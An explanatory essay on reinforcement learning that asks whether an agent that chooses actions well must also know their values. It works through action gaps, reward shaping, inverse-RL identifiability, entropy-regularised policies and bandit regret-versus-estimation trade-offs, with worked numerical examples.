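# Does choosing good actions imply knowing how good actions are?

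## What it means to choose an action and to value one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it reward. Such agents play Go and video games, control robots and, in the form of language models, write software. Some choose actions extremely well. People who have such an agent often also want to use it to judge how good a move was, how likely a plan is to succeed, or whether another agent's action made sense. It is natural to expect that an agent that chooses well can also judge actions, because picking the best action seems to mean working out how good each one is and then taking the top one.

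Some agents choose actions by estimating how good they are, but others choose well without an explicit estimate of how good anything is. So whether choosing good actions implies knowing how good they are depends on what "knowing how good" and "implies" mean.

### States, rewards and values

At each step, an agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In chess, the state is the position, an action is a legal move, and the reward might be 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, uses "state" only for a complete description of the world and "observation" for a partial one. A poker player has only an observation, because they can't see the other hands.

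The return is the total reward the agent collects from some moment on. Over a fixed number of steps, it can be a plain sum. When a task has no natural end, researchers usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It may always give the same action for the same state, or it may assign a probability to each action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. A common design computes a score for each action, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. Adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change those probabilities, so the scores need not correspond to amounts of reward.

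The state value, V, is the expected return from a state when the agent follows a stated policy from there on. The action value, Q, is the expected return when the agent takes a given action now and follows the stated policy afterwards. "Expected" means averaged over chance, both in the environment and in the policy. V is therefore the average of the Q values in a state, with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it. The difference between the two is the advantage:

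advantage of action a in state s = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average.

In the example used from here on, an agent has three actions, A, B and C. It receives a reward of 1 if its task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no discounting. The task succeeds with probability 0.70 after A, 0.60 after B and 0.10 after C. With these rewards, the probabilities are the action values. If the policy takes A 80% of the time and B 20%, the state value is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.68, and the advantages are +0.02 for A, −0.08 for B and −0.58 for C. If the policy always takes A, the state value rises to 0.70 and the advantages become 0, −0.10 and −0.60.

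The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, here 0.10. Regret is the reward lost by not taking the best action. It is 0.10 for B and 0.60 for C.

### Four ways of being right about actions

"Knowing how good actions are" can mean any of four abilities, from weakest to strongest: naming the best action, ranking all the actions, measuring the differences in value between them, and giving each action's correct absolute value. Someone who has the absolute values can subtract them to get the differences, sort them to get the ranking, and pick the highest to find the best action. But having a weaker ability doesn't guarantee having a stronger one.

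Choosing an action is only a comparison, so it requires knowing which action is best but not how good it is. Lin and Zhou (2019) built a training method on this point in *Ranking Policy Gradient*. They train the agent on "relative action values", scores that have to put the same action on top as the true values do. The sizes of these scores don't measure return, or even differences in return as advantages do. Part of their motive was practical. They write that on complicated tasks, learned values can match the relative order of the actions while the absolute values are "hardly accurate".

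Three sets of scores for A, B and C show how the abilities come apart.

| Scores for A, B, C | Top action | Ranking | Differences | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values: 0.70, 0.60, 0.10 | A | A, B, C | 0.10 and 0.50 | exact |
| Scrambled: 0.95, 0.20, 0.90 | A | wrong (C above B) | wrong | off by up to 0.80 |
| Shifted: 0.30, 0.20, −0.30 | A | right | right | each 0.40 too low |
| Close: 0.64, 0.65, 0.10 | B | wrong (B above A) | nearly right | within 0.06 |

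An agent that follows the scrambled scores chooses the best action as long as A is available. If A is blocked, it takes C, with a regret of 0.50 relative to B. The scores also rate C almost as high as A, so they would mislead anyone who used them to judge how good the actions are. The agent's past choices would not reveal this, because it has never made a mistake in this state.

The shifted scores survive every comparison among the three actions. They fail when something from outside enters the comparison. Offer the agent a certain 0.50 for walking away and it should refuse, since A is worth 0.70. By its own scores A is worth 0.30, so it walks. (The score for C is also negative, which no probability can be, but a shift in the other direction might not give itself away like that.)

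Errors of this sort are hard to detect in real systems. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) defines value error as the estimated action value minus the true action value of a stated policy, and points out that researchers often cannot measure it because finding the true value requires a full model of the environment. The usual substitute is to check whether the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. Estimates that are all wrong by the same amount nearly pass this check, because the error appears on both sides of the equation and mostly cancels. With a discount factor of 0.99, estimates that are all 100 too high violate the equation by only 1. Estimates that are off by 1, up or down at random, also violate it by 1 on average, even though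 they are a hundred times closer to the true values.

The close scores are by far the most accurate of the three sets in absolute terms, but they are the only ones that lead to the wrong action. A is 0.06 too low and B is 0.05 too high, and together these errors slightly exceed the gap of 0.10. If every error had been smaller than half the action gap, the choice would have been safe. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) point out that only the values of the optimal actions matter in an exact solution, whereas small errors in an approximate one can make the wrong action score highest. They therefore altered the learning rule to lower the values of inferior actions and widen the gap. The altered rule deliberately gets ordinary action values wrong, yet it produced better play on Atari games, so a designer who cares only about choices may have good reason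 to make the values less accurate.

The size of the gap also determines how much value a wrong choice loses. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that when the gap is small, a wrong choice is more likely but causes little regret. Where gaps are wide, value estimates can be quite inaccurate over a large part of the state space without changing any choices. Both a good record of choices and an occasional wrong choice are therefore weak evidence about how accurate the value estimates are.

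### Whose values, and of which actions

An action's value is defined only relative to a policy, which is how the agent chooses its later actions. A queen sacrifice may win for a grandmaster but lose for a beginner who cannot find the follow-up. The move's action value under the agent's own policy is the outcome to expect if the agent carries on as it usually does. Its action value under the best policy is the outcome to expect with ideal play from then on.

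The best action can depend on whether the agent or an ideal player makes the later moves. Suppose we change the example so that B's value of 0.60 comes from the agent's poor play afterwards, and an ideal player would succeed 90% of the time after B and 75% after A. The agent should then take A, given how it will play, while an ideal player should take B. Both "choosing well" and "valuing correctly" therefore depend on whose later play is assumed, and a fair test of an agent has to make the same assumption for both.

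Training methods differ in which of these values they aim to estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes two nearly identical algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. Both move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of an action in the next state. SARSA uses the action the agent will actually take in that state, so it estimates the values of the policy in use, including its occasional experiments. Q-learning uses the action with the highest current estimate, so it estimates the values of the best policy. The guarantee that Q-learning reaches those values applies only when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state and continues to try each one indefinitely.

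In practice, an agent's value estimates may not match either policy's values. In *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making*, Chan, De Asis and Sutton (2020) tracked Q-learning on a two-state problem and found that its estimates moved outside the set of values that any policy could have. Such estimates may still rank the right action highest, but they don't predict the return from any policy the agent could follow.

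State value depends only on what the policy does, while action value also covers actions the agent would never take. OpenAI defines action value for an arbitrary action "which may not have come from the policy". An agent that always takes A can learn that its state is worth 0.70 by counting its own successes, but it has no data on C. Judging often involves actions like C. For example, a person who asks an expert to review a beginner's game mostly wants to hear about moves the expert would not have played.

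An action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards, as an example from Bellemare and colleagues shows. An agent can eat cake, for a reward of 1 and an even chance of ending up in a bad state permanently, or abstain for no reward. They set the penalty for the bad state so that abstaining is better by a small margin, ε. With ε = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the action value of cake under the best policy is −0.10, which is the value of eating once and then abstaining forever. A policy of eating cake at every opportunity is worth about −0.18. So even an exact action value for a rejected action does not give the value of a policy that always takes it. This also affects how much an estimation error can matter. An agent that overestimates the value of cake by slightly more than 0.10 will eat at every opportunity, and so loses about 0.18 rather than 0.10.

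### Three readings of "implies"

The word "implies" has three readings here, and the sections that follow test each of them.

On the logical reading, good choices determine the values, so someone who knew what the agent does in every state could in principle work out how good each action is. The implication fails if two sets of values can differ and still agree on every best choice. The three-action example shows that a single choice of A is compatible with very different values for all three actions. It doesn't show whether the implication also fails for an agent that chooses well in many connected states or in pursuit of many different goals, since each further choice rules out some sets of values.

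The by-product reading concerns training rather than logic. Even if choices alone do not determine the values of actions, the process that makes an agent good at choosing may also leave accurate value estimates somewhere in it. An agent trained by Q-learning has value estimates by design, since it chooses by comparing them, but they are not necessarily accurate. Other training methods adjust the policy directly, sometimes with the help of a critic, a separate network trained to predict values. It is an open question whether the network that chooses actions in such an agent also carries usable value estimates. Only measurement can answer this, and the answer may differ between systems.

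On the extraction reading, the agent need not hold any values, as long as someone can extract them from it with modest effort. The standard method is the rollout, which runs a policy forward from a given point to find the outcome. Murphy explains that one estimates an action's value by starting many rollouts with that action, letting the policy choose what follows, and averaging the returns. This works for rejected actions as well as chosen ones, and it gives absolute values as well as the differences between them.

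The number of rollouts needed depends on how small a difference one wants to detect. With 100 rollouts for each action in the example, the measured difference between A and B has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance could easily hide the true gap of 0.10. With 1,000 for each, the standard error falls to about 0.02. A few dozen would be enough to show that C is worse. The method also requires a simulator or some other way of returning to the same state repeatedly, which is possible in a board game but not in a negotiation or a medical treatment. It measures an action's value under the policy that plays the continuations, so a player who opens well but finishes badly will get low estimates for good openings.

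## What a good policy does and does not determine about action values

Rollouts recover action values from rewards, but on the logical reading, the agent's choices alone would be enough. This seems plausible because a good agent takes the highest-valued action in every state, and the Bellman equation relates the values in different states. An observer who knows the agent's choice in every state therefore has many constraints on the values, which should be enough to determine them.

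Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the choices supply only inequalities and the equations that link the states contain rewards the observer doesn't know. An observer who knows the rewards and how the environment responds to each action can solve the Bellman equation for any policy, including a terrible one, so the agent's skill contributes nothing to the result. The case worth examining is therefore one where the observer has the policy, and perhaps a model of the environment, but not the rewards.

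### One policy fits many value tables

The choice of A in the running example fits the true values of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.10, but it also fits 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, where the choice hardly matters, and 1, 0 and 0, where only A has any value. If each value could be anything from 0 to 1 and all tables of values were equally likely, seeing the agent take A would rule out two thirds of the tables. Learning its full ranking of the three actions would rule out five sixths. Even then, the values could change without changing the ranking, as long as they stayed in the same order. Squaring the true values, for example, gives 0.49, 0.36 and 0.01. The transformation could also differ between states, with squares in one and cube roots in the next.

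It might seem that the links between states forbid such changes. They don't, as a short construction shows. Write down any number at all, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. Then define the rewards by

reward(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the highest Q in the next state)

With these rewards, the invented numbers satisfy the Bellman equation for the best policy. That equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, so the numbers are the correct action values for the invented rewards. Every value table is therefore correct for some task, and all tables with the same top action in each state share a best policy. The links between states help an observer infer action values from a policy only if the observer already knows something about the rewards, for instance that they are zero until the end of the game.

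### Changing the reward without changing the policy

Designers often add rewards during training to guide an agent towards its goal, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for states where the task ends. On every step from a state s to a state s′, add to the reward

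γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based reward shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to each reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. The next step subtracts what this step added, so over a whole run everything cancels except −Φ(s), where s is the starting state. This term is the same whichever action the agent takes, so all the action values in a state shift by the same amount, and their order and differences don't change.

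Suppose the start state in the example has a potential of 0.40 and every other state has 0. The action values become 0.30, 0.20 and −0.30, the shifted scores from the earlier table. These values are correct for an agent that pays a fee of 0.40 to begin. Its choices among A, B and C would not distinguish it from an agent that begins for free.

Without this cancellation, the added rewards can change the best policy. If an agent gets a bonus each time it reaches a checkpoint and no penalty for leaving, its best policy may be to circle the checkpoint forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaping to added rewards that don't come from a potential. They also prove that any change beyond adding potential-based rewards and multiplying all rewards by a positive number may alter the best policy, unless one assumes something about the environment.

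Watching an agent learn doesn't necessarily reveal its action values either. Wiewiora (2011) compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose initial action values are higher by Φ(s). The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. Yet their action-value estimates always differ by Φ(s).

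In one fixed environment, even more reward functions fit the same policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all of them. Choose any value for each state. A reward function then fits if, in every state, the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals the chosen value for the best actions and falls below it for all the others. It can fall below by any amount. So an optimal policy determines neither the level of the values in a state nor the size of any gap. (The theorem is about a policy that gives every tied best action some probability. An agent that always takes the same one of two tied actions doesn't even show that they are tied.)

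These results come from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, use the term degeneracy for the problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a constant reward, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call pathological. If the reward is 1 on every step and γ = 0.9, every action in every state is worth 10, so every policy is optimal. To get a single answer, Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but the wide gaps between action values then come from the tie-breaking rule, since the agent would have behaved the same way if the true gaps had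 been tiny.

### When probabilities do determine differences

An agent that sometimes takes inferior actions can reveal much more than one that never does, provided that its mistakes follow the right pattern. Suppose it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random its choices are:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z

Z is the sum of the exponentials over all the actions in the state. It is the same for every action, so it drops out when one probability is divided by another:

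π(a) / π(b) = exp((Q(a) − Q(b)) / τ)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

τ × log(π(a) / π(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b)

So the difference between two actions' values is τ times the log of the ratio of their probabilities. The example below uses τ = 0.1.

| Action | Value Q | exp(Q/0.1) | Probability | 0.1 × log-ratio to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1,096.6 | 0.730 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 403.4 | 0.268 | −0.10 |
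| C | 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.0018 | −0.60 |

The last column recovers both gaps exactly, including the one for an action that the agent takes less than twice in a thousand choices. Skalse and colleagues found something similar for people who compare pairs of behaviours. If the person never errs, their answers give only the order of the behaviours, but if their errors become more frequent in exactly this exponential way as the two behaviours get closer in value, the error rates also show how far apart the behaviours are in value.

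An agent might choose this way because many training methods add a bonus for randomness, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, the sum of −π(a) log π(a) over the actions. It is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and about 1.10 for one that spreads its choices evenly over three actions. Suppose the agent maximises its expected value plus τ times the entropy. At the best mixture, moving a little probability between actions a and b can't increase this total. Per unit of probability, a move from b to a changes the expected value by Q(a) − Q(b) and the entropy by log π(b) − log π(a). Setting the total effect to zero gives the same identity, Q(a) − Q(b) = τ(log π(a) − log π(b)).

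Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to tasks with many steps. The optimal policy has the exponential form in every state when the bonus is included. Without it, and with no ties, the optimal policy puts all its probability on one action, so the differences in value can't be recovered from the policy. They used the relationship to build an agent in which one network serves as both policy and critic. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) notes that methods that adjust the policy directly, with an entropy term, solve for the optimal action values up to an additive constant. This is the best case for the logical reading, since a method aimed only at choosing well arrives at correct differences in value.

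*Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) derives a version that gives advantages directly. Once training has converged, if the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, an action's advantage equals the temperature times the sum of its log-probability and the policy's entropy in that state. For A, this is 0.1 × (−0.315 + 0.594) = 0.028. Subtracting the policy's average return in the example, 0.672, from A's value of 0.70 also gives 0.028.

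### What the probabilities leave open

The absolute level of the action values remains unknown. The shifted values of 0.30, 0.20 and −0.30 produce exactly the same probabilities as the true ones, since they differ only by a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal (with the entropy bonus) and those state values correct. They also note that with n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1), one too few per state, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

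*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same answer in terms of rewards. Two reward functions produce the same policy of this kind if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average reward the same. The second change has no effect on action values, so such a policy determines the action values except for the effect of potential shaping. The missing number matters when the agent must compare its options with something outside the state, such as the certain 0.50 for walking away.

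Cao and colleagues show that if two agents have the same rewards but different discount factors or sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the rewards up to a single constant. This constant changes the action values but not the agents' behaviour. With γ = 0.9, for example, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 10.

The observer also needs to know τ. Without it, the probabilities in the example show only that C is six times as far below A as B is. Knowing that the values are probabilities of success limits τ to at most one sixth, because C can't be more than 1 below A.

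The identity may also recover a different kind of value. In the version that Nachum and colleagues use, action values include the randomness bonuses the agent will collect later as well as future reward. Suppose B led to one last choice among ten equally good ways to finish, each with a 60% chance of success. That choice would add 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, to the value of B. The agent would then take B almost four times as often as A, and applying the identity would give B a value 0.13 higher than A's, although B still succeeds less often. Skalse and colleagues therefore distinguish agents that apply the exponential rule to ordinary optimal values from agents that apply it to values that include the bonuses. One can't tell from the probabilities alone which kind of agent produced them.

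The action probabilities also do not show whether the agent follows the exponential rule. If it doesn't, the formula still gives an answer, but that answer can be wrong. Many Q-learning agents take their top-scoring action most of the time and otherwise pick at random. If such an agent takes A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the formula with τ = 0.1 puts both B and C about 0.29 below A, but the true gaps are 0.10 and 0.60. For the policy used earlier, which takes A 80% of the time, B 20% and C never, the formula gives incorrect gaps of 0.14 for B and infinity for C.

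Neural networks trained with an entropy bonus are an intermediate case. O'Donoghue and colleagues write that their formula is unlikely to hold exactly for these networks, though it may hold approximately if the network is flexible enough. Training can settle with some mismatch left between log-probabilities and values, because it settles once no small change to the network's parameters would reduce that mismatch. They nevertheless used the formula to estimate action values from a policy, improved the estimates with Q-learning, and got better results across the full set of Atari games than either a standard actor-critic method or Q-learning alone. This shows that the estimates were useful for training, but not that they were accurate.

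Another reason to distrust the formula for unlikely actions is that training provides little incentive to correct errors in their probabilities. If a network gives C a probability of 0.0002 where the exponential rule would give 0.0018, its expected return changes by only about 0.001, but the formula puts C's value about 0.22 too low. The logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities, although these errors have the least effect on behaviour. Measurements are needed to determine how well the probabilities of trained language models work as value estimates.

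### Why inaccurate values can still produce good play

Even an agent that chooses by comparing value estimates can choose well when those estimates are poor. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why agents often perform very close to optimally while their value estimates are still far off. His example is a random walk along a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95, in which he updated the value estimates by applying the Bellman equation once per round. After k rounds, the largest error in the values had shrunk roughly in proportion to 0.95^k, and the performance loss roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). After 50 rounds, these factors are about 0.08 and 0.009.

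Since errors below half the action gap can't change a choice, estimates that are all within ε of the true values allow a wrong choice only where the gap is at most 2ε, and it then costs at most 2ε. So the damage depends on how many states have narrow gaps. Farahmand's condition limits their share. For some constants c > 0 and ζ ≥ 0, and for every t > 0,

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c × t^ζ

The probability is over states, weighted by how often the best policy visits them. States where the two actions tie don't count, because neither choice is wrong. A large ζ means narrow gaps are rare. Setting ζ = 0 and c = 1 imposes no assumption.

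Under this condition, a wrong choice is possible in at most a fraction c × (2ε)^ζ of the states and costs at most 2ε each time. Multiplying the two and allowing for later steps gives the theorem:

performance loss ≤ C × c × (2ε)^(1+ζ)

The factor C accounts for mistakes adding up over time and possibly leading the agent into states the best policy rarely visits. It is at least 1/(1 − γ) and can be much larger.

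Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that c = 1 and ζ = 1, and no value is off by more than 0.05. Wrong choices are then possible in at most a tenth of the states and lose at most 0.10 each, so the average loss is at most 0.01 before multiplying by C. Without the condition, the bound would be 0.10. If the errors shrink tenfold, the bound shrinks a hundredfold. If one knows only the average squared error and not the largest error, the bound in this example shrinks more slowly, with the error to the power of 4/3 instead of 2.

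Farahmand proved the theorem only for two actions and left the extension to more for later work, but the reasoning behind it is more general. It implies that training for good play need not produce accurate values. Once the errors in a state are below half its action gap, reducing them further doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so a training signal that depends only on behaviour doesn't push them any lower. Where gaps are narrow, as in a won chess position with many winning moves, even ranking the actions wrongly hardly affects the result. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* adds that good policies are sometimes simpler to represent and learn than good value functions. When they are, a network with limited capacity may learn to choose good actions before it learns their values, or may never learn their values.

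### Improving play by distorting values

Bellemare and colleagues use this slack deliberately in their altered learning rules. One rule, a variant of an older method called advantage learning, computes the ordinary new estimate for an action, then subtracts a fraction α of the amount by which the action's current estimate falls short of the best estimate in that state. Because every update repeats the subtraction, the shortfall settles where it equals the true gap plus α times itself, or the true gap divided by 1 − α. With α = 0.5, the estimates for A, B and C settle at 0.70, 0.50 and −0.50. The gap between A and B doubles to 0.20, so the choice of A survives errors of up to 0.10 in each estimate. The estimate for C is now negative, so it cannot be a probability.

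Bellemare and colleagues consider a family of such rules, which may lower an estimate, relative to the ordinary update, by up to α times the current shortfall, for any fixed α below 1. They prove that if the agent keeps a separate entry for every action in every state, the highest estimate in each state still converges to the correct state value, and inferior actions still end up below it. The estimates for inferior actions need not converge.

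One rule in the family, presented as a curiosity, changes an estimate only when the change would affect which action ranks highest. Many different tables of values are stable under this rule, so the final estimates can depend on the initial ones, but they all lead to an optimal policy. Two agents trained with this rule on the same task could therefore both act optimally while their value estimates differ for almost every action they reject.

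Bellemare and colleagues tested the rules on Atari games by changing only the learning rule of DQN, an agent that learns action values with a neural network. Across 60 games, the advantage-learning version scored significantly better than the original on 37 and worse on one. The median improvement was 8.4%, and the mean, which a few large gains pulled up, was 27.0%. They argue that wider gaps between action values are especially useful where each action lasts a fraction of a second, because a single action makes little difference to the outcome and the true gaps are tiny.

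In an episode of Space Invaders, the altered rules gave lower, more realistic state values than DQN did, so the results don't show that accuracy is always harmful. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that this is because taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to give a number that is too high, especially when the estimates are close together. Lowering the values of inferior actions reduces that bias. The same change may thus have made the estimates better for judging how well the agent is doing, but worse for judging how bad a rejected action was.

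### From good values to good choices

The implication is much safer in the other direction. An agent with exactly correct values for the best policy can choose optimally by taking the highest one, at least when it faces an environment and not an opponent. With approximate values, it can lose only so much. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier guarantee that small errors cannot produce arbitrarily bad performance, and extended it to Q-learning. If no action value is off by more than ε, the loss from always taking the highest-scoring action is at most

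2ε / (1 − γ)

Each choice can lose up to 2ε in value, as before, and the agent may choose badly at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give a bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) for estimates of state values. An agent that has only state values also needs a model of the environment to compare actions, because it has to work out where each one leads.

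With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound on action values allows a loss of 0.20. With γ = 0.99 it allows 2, which guarantees nothing if the return must lie between 0 and 1. The bound covers the worst case, and actual losses are often much smaller. In the cake example, errors of just over 0.05 in each action value are enough to cause the loss of about 0.18, while the bound allows about 1.0. The agent loses less because it soon lands in the bad state, where it can make no further mistakes.

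So approximately correct values guarantee approximately good choices, but not vice versa, and the guarantee weakens as the horizon gets longer.

### Mixed strategies

In games against an opponent, even exact action values may not determine what to do. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both play each move a third of the time. Against such an opponent, each move wins, loses and ties equally often, so all three are worth 0. An agent that knows these values exactly and looks for the highest has no basis for choosing among the moves. If it always plays rock, it still averages 0 until the opponent notices and switches to paper, after which it loses every game.

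Applying the exponential rule to three equal values gives each move a probability of a third, which is correct here only because the payoffs are symmetric. Suppose that when rock beats scissors, the winner takes 2 points from the loser instead of 1. The equilibrium is then to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Every move is still worth 0 against an opponent who plays this way. The exponential rule therefore still gives each move a third, and an opponent who always plays rock would win a third of a point per game on average against an agent that followed it.

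Inferring values from the policy also fails. With τ = 0.1, the log-ratio formula puts paper about 0.07 above rock because the agent plays it twice as often, but the two are worth the same. Actions that a player mixes at equilibrium always have equal value, because if one were worth more, the player would gain by playing it more often. Their frequencies depend on the opponent's payoffs, because they must leave the opponent nothing to exploit. For example, a poker player who bluffs with a certain hand a fifth of the time at equilibrium gets the same expected return from bluffing with it as from not bluffing. The frequency matters only because an opponent could exploit a higher or lower one after learning of it.

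## Why experience gathered by choosing well is poor evidence about rejected actions

Training an agent to choose well might also give it accurate action values as a by-product, even though its choices don't determine those values. This depends partly on what the agent has seen. An agent that learns from its own actions sees only the results of the actions it takes, and the better it chooses, the less often it takes bad ones.

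### The multi-armed bandit

The simplest form of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. It has one state and a fixed set of actions, called arms. In each round, the learner pulls one arm and receives a random reward, but doesn't see what rewards the other arms would have given. The learner's cumulative regret is the sum of its regret over all rounds.

The learner has to try every arm to find the best one, but each trial of an inferior arm adds to its regret. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average reward, then pulls the arm with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the arm gets more trials and widens very slowly as rounds pass, so the learner never abandons an arm for good but returns to a bad one less and less often.

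In the running example, a rough estimate is enough to rule out C, because its value is 0.60 below A's. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds the learner has tried A 9,700 times, B 280 times and C 20 times.

| Action | True value | Trials | Regret | Standard error | Standard error with equal trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 9,700 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.60 | 280 | 28 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
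| C | 0.10 | 20 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

The total regret is 40 successes, and always taking A would bring 7,000 on average, so the learner chooses almost perfectly. Splitting the trials equally would have given a regret of about 2,330. But the learner knows little about C except that it is bad. In about one run in eight, C fails all 20 times and gets an estimate of 0. About as often, it succeeds at least four times and gets an estimate of 0.20 or more. Neither error affects the choice of A, but both matter for judging which of two bad actions is worse. If a fourth action had a true value of 0.20 and also 20 trials, the standard error of the difference between it and C would be 0.11, which is larger than the difference itself.

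Running the learner for longer adds little evidence about the rejected actions. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes a bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. In the long run, a learner with the lowest achievable regret pulls each inferior arm about log(T)/KL times in T rounds. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one trial gives that the arm is not the best. For 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 410 trials of B and 12 of C, the same order of magnitude as the split above. Doubling the number of rounds adds about 31 trials of B and less than one of C. To halve the standard error for C, the learner needs four times as many trials of it, which by this formula takes 10^16 rounds.

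### The trade-off between regret and estimation error

Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, proved that no learner can avoid this conflict. Their motivating case is a clinical trial, where doctors want to give patients the better treatment but also want to measure how much better it is. Let the error be the expected absolute error in the estimated difference between two arms. Then, for any rule for choosing arms and any method of estimation,

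worst case of (error × √regret) ≥ a constant

The worst case is over all the problems the learner might face, and the constant doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the difference between the arms stays the same as the experiment gets longer.

The proof uses two problems that differ only in the inferior arm's average reward, which is 0 in the first and −2φ in the second. The good arm averages ξ in both, so the difference between the arms is ξ or ξ + 2φ. Only pulls of the inferior arm help tell the problems apart. Each pull gives at most about 16φ²/3 of information, measured by KL divergence, and adds ξ to the regret in the first problem. A learner with regret R in the first problem has therefore pulled the inferior arm R/ξ times on average, and its total information is at most about 16φ²R/(3ξ). If φ is small compared with √(ξ/R),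 this is too little to tell the problems apart reliably, so any estimate of the difference must be off by at least φ in one of them with substantial probability. The error is therefore at least of order 1/√R.

Suppose C might be worth either 0.10 or 0.20. The learner should take A in both cases, so knowing which value is right would not change its choice. In 20 trials, C would succeed about twice if it is worth 0.10 and about four times if it is worth 0.20, so the two values are easy to confuse. A hundred trials would usually distinguish them, but if C is worth 0.10, the extra 80 trials would add 48 to the regret and more than double the total.

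A learner can choose how much regret to accept in exchange for more accurate estimates. In one of Simchi-Levi and Wang's designs, after ruling out an arm, the learner still tries it in round t with probability roughly 1/t^α. Over n rounds, regret grows roughly as n^(1−α) and the estimation error shrinks as n^(−(1−α)/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, for 10,000 rounds and α = 0, the regret is of order 10,000 and the error of order 0.01, as in an ordinary randomised trial. With α = 0.5, they are of order 100 and 0.1. In simulations with two arms, the randomised trial gave the most reliable estimates, but its regret was proportional to the number of rounds. At higher values of α, the estimates were still close to the truth on average over 1,000 runs, but they varied much more from run to run.

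Later work extended the result to more complicated choices. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) covers cases where one person's treatment can affect other people's outcomes, as a vaccine does. It also drops the assumption that differences have a fixed size. Zhang and Wang proved that with m options and at least m rounds, the product of error and √regret is at least of order √m in the worst case. With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, a learner with regret of order 1,000 then has a worst-case error at least of order 0.3, compared with 0.1 if it spreads its trials evenly. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off when rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studied learners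 that choose several items at once, such as a set of advertisements. If the learner sees only the total reward, it may be unable to estimate some items. For example, if two items always appear together, the totals can't separate their contributions.

### Naming the best action is cheaper than measuring the others

Low regret can even make the learner slightly worse at naming the best action. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, considered a learner that experiments for n rounds and then recommends one arm. Its simple regret is the regret of that one recommendation. Suppose the learner guarantees that its cumulative regret grows no faster than f(n) on any problem with success-or-failure rewards. With at least three arms, all with different success rates below 1, its expected simple regret is then at least

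(Δ/2) × exp(−D × f(n))

for some ordering of the arms, where Δ is the action gap and D is a constant that depends on the problem. The ordering matters because a learner that always recommends the first arm may happen to be right.

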